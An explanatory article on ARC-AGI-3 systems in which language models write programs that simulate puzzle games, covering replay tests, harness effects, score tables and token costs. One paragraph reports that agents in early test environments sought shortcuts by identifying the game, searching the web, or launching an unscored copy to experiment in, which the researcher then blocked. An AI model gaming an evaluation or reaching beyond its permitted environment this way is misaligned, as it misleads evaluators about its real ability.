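Planning inside the program takes almost no compute. The square can be in at most 256 positions and the L in four orientations, so the invented game has no more than 1,024 states. A search that visits each state once finds the shortest solution in a fraction of a second, without taking any actions in the real game.

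### The record of play as a checker

Rodionov's own system, which also has a model write the game as a program, uses a particularly strict test. The program must redraw the grid after every recorded action, and all 4,096 cells must match. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle usually has three output grids to test a program against, whereas a player who takes 94 actions on a level has 94. (Most cells stay the same from one grid to the next, so the difference in information is smaller.)

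But checking a program against the record can't reveal mistakes about things that haven't happened yet. If the blue square has never touched a red cell, a program can pass whether it treats red cells as harmless or as ending the game. Similarly, after one visit to the white cross, "turn the L by 90 degrees" and "replace the L with the next pattern in a list" may both fit the record.

The goal is even harder to check, because the record contains no example of winning until the player completes a level. Even then, the player may have won for a reason the program leaves out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models that scored under 0.5% on the semi-private games. According to Rodionov, the failures included cases where a model completed an early level without learning a rule that worked on later ones.

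A program can also pass by memorising exceptions. Rodionov's system lets the model override unexplained visual details, but reports each override as a warning. Between levels, it prompts the model to replace special cases with shared rules, on the principle that simpler programs are more likely to work in new situations.

A player can obtain another example, unlike the solver of an ordinary ARC puzzle. In the invented game, crossing the white cross again might show which of the two rules is wrong. *OPINE-World* (2026), by David Courtis, Wenhao Li and Scott Sanner, explores to find errors in its current program. One agent plays while another rewrites the program and looks for cases where it fails. Constraint solvers use a similar loop when they look for an input on which a candidate program fails, but here the player must take an action to find out the right output.

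Rodionov found that agents may look for easier ways to get evidence than playing the scored game. Early versions of the test environment let an agent discover which game it was playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the game and experiment there without being scored. Rodionov blocked all three before running the experiments described below.

### What Schema's scores show

Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 played every game first, and Fable 5 replayed those on which Opus scored below 80. The GPT-5.6 Sol run followed the same procedure with two levels of reasoning effort instead of two models. Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score for each game, so a replay could not lower the result. A player meeting an unknown game would not have a score for deciding when to start again with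 a stronger model.

Without Schema, the same models did far worse. On the public games, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33%. The Decoder, citing ARC Prize, reports that Fable-class models reached about 20%.

Much of this gap came from the standard harness, not from the lack of a game program. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 grids, fewer than half the grids in an average level played at human pace. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

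The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and anyone can study them. In April 2026, ARC Prize listed its own harness, described as having "maximum human intelligence" built in, which scored 95.3% on the public games. At the time, the best models scored about half a percent on the semi-private games.

### Does the model need to write a program?

Rodionov tested this directly by giving the same coding agent four sets of instructions. The first required it only to keep a description of the game in words. The second also required a program that modeled the game, the third added regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth added the exact replay test, ready-made tools and a fixed format for the program. The agent could write and run Python at any time under all four. The table gives the average score on the 25 public games, with one run per game.

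| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | not run | not run | 99.0% |
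| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | not run | not run | 98.8% |

Requiring a program did not reliably raise the score, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered it. The version with the replay test always scored highest, but in the first four rows it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with words only. A better model made a larger difference. GPT-5.5 at high effort, with only a description in words, beat GPT-5.4's best result using less than a third of the tokens.

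The smaller differences are unreliable because they come from single runs. In one game, the tested program with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.76%, while the description in words scored 90.56%. That game alone moved the average by 3.4 points, more than the tested program's 2.3-point lead in that row. The last two rows also use an improved harness, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

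GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.0% with only a description in words, slightly more than with Schema. OpenAI's harness, which kept the model's reasoning but gave it no tools, scored 38.3% on the same games. The two harnesses differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that letting the model run code when useful matters more than requiring it to maintain a complete simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so it may have seen them in training, although Rodionov hid their names.

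The ARC Prize community leaderboard lists other systems that write programs to model the games. These are their scores on the public games in 2026:

| System | Month | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | July | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Rodionov's system | July | 99.0% | $400 |
| NOOA (Nvidia) | July | 85.1% | $332 |
| *OPINE-World* | July | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| DreamTeam | May | 38.1% | $18,000 |
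| Polyphony | July | 19.8% | $115 |

These systems differ in many ways besides their use of programs, so the scores in the table don't show which designs are better. They do show that writing a program that models the game doesn't guarantee a high score.

Some systems do as well with less structure. Strands Agents, a general toolkit for building agents, scored 99.95% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, which wrote 734 scripts for the 25 games. The toolkit's design draws on PRO-LONG, a method that keeps the history in a log outside the conversation and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness at similar scores. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 contest's paper prize, according to Faisal, for an approach that lets a model search the full record of play with code.

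Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The team had won an earlier milestone prize with a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that plays by writing and running Python. The other two milestone winners had their models choose actions directly. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools lowered Tufa's results and that the team credited its progress to better base models and using images. This fits Sutton's essay, because code is a general tool and people had not decided in advance what the model should do with it.

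### Models without a game simulator

By late 2026 the strongest models could reach Schema's scores without a specialised harness. ARC Prize tests models with a standard harness and with a provider adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI did in July.

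| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, which must come from a different setup than its 81.2% score. GPT-6 Astra's scores are for the semi-private games, so they are stronger evidence of generality than Schema's results on the public ones.

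The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A continuous history of the game seems to have helped more than extended reasoning before each move.

In the standard harness, however, higher reasoning effort raised the score and lowered the cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model solved games in fewer actions at higher effort, and so needed fewer calls and tokens. Sampling more programs for an ARC puzzle never saves money this way, because the extra programs don't make any later step cheaper.

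These models do part of what Schema does, but in their own notes. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing game mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand, similar to a small domain-specific language, to track the state and plan its moves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections. The standard harness provides no tools, so the models couldn't run these rules as code. They had to work out the consequences themselves, and nothing external checked the rules against the record. It isn't known whether GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 use similar notes.

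### The price of an action

Program search on ARC puzzles uses compute to find a rule in a fixed set of examples. In these games, it can also reduce the number of examples a player needs, and Rodionov's last pair of runs gives a rough estimate of the compute this takes. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels in both runs. It took 10,111 actions with a description in words and 7,758 with a tested program, 23% fewer. Its token use rose from the equivalent of 30.6 million output tokens to 103.5 million, or about 31,000 more for each action saved. Those 31,000 tokens would cost roughly a dollar at GPT-5.5's list price.

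Outside a benchmark, that price would not be worth paying for a move in a computer game, but it would be well worth paying if every action were a laboratory experiment that took a day. The price should also fall as compute gets cheaper. However, requiring a program may save fewer actions as models improve, since the version without that requirement already used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

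Programs that model real experiments would also be harder to check. The replay test works because a game's whole grid is visible and a correct program can reproduce it exactly. Experimental measurements contain noise, so a test would have to accept approximate matches, and more wrong programs would pass. Rodionov did not test noisy or much longer tasks, where the work of maintaining a program and the benefit of having one could both be quite different.
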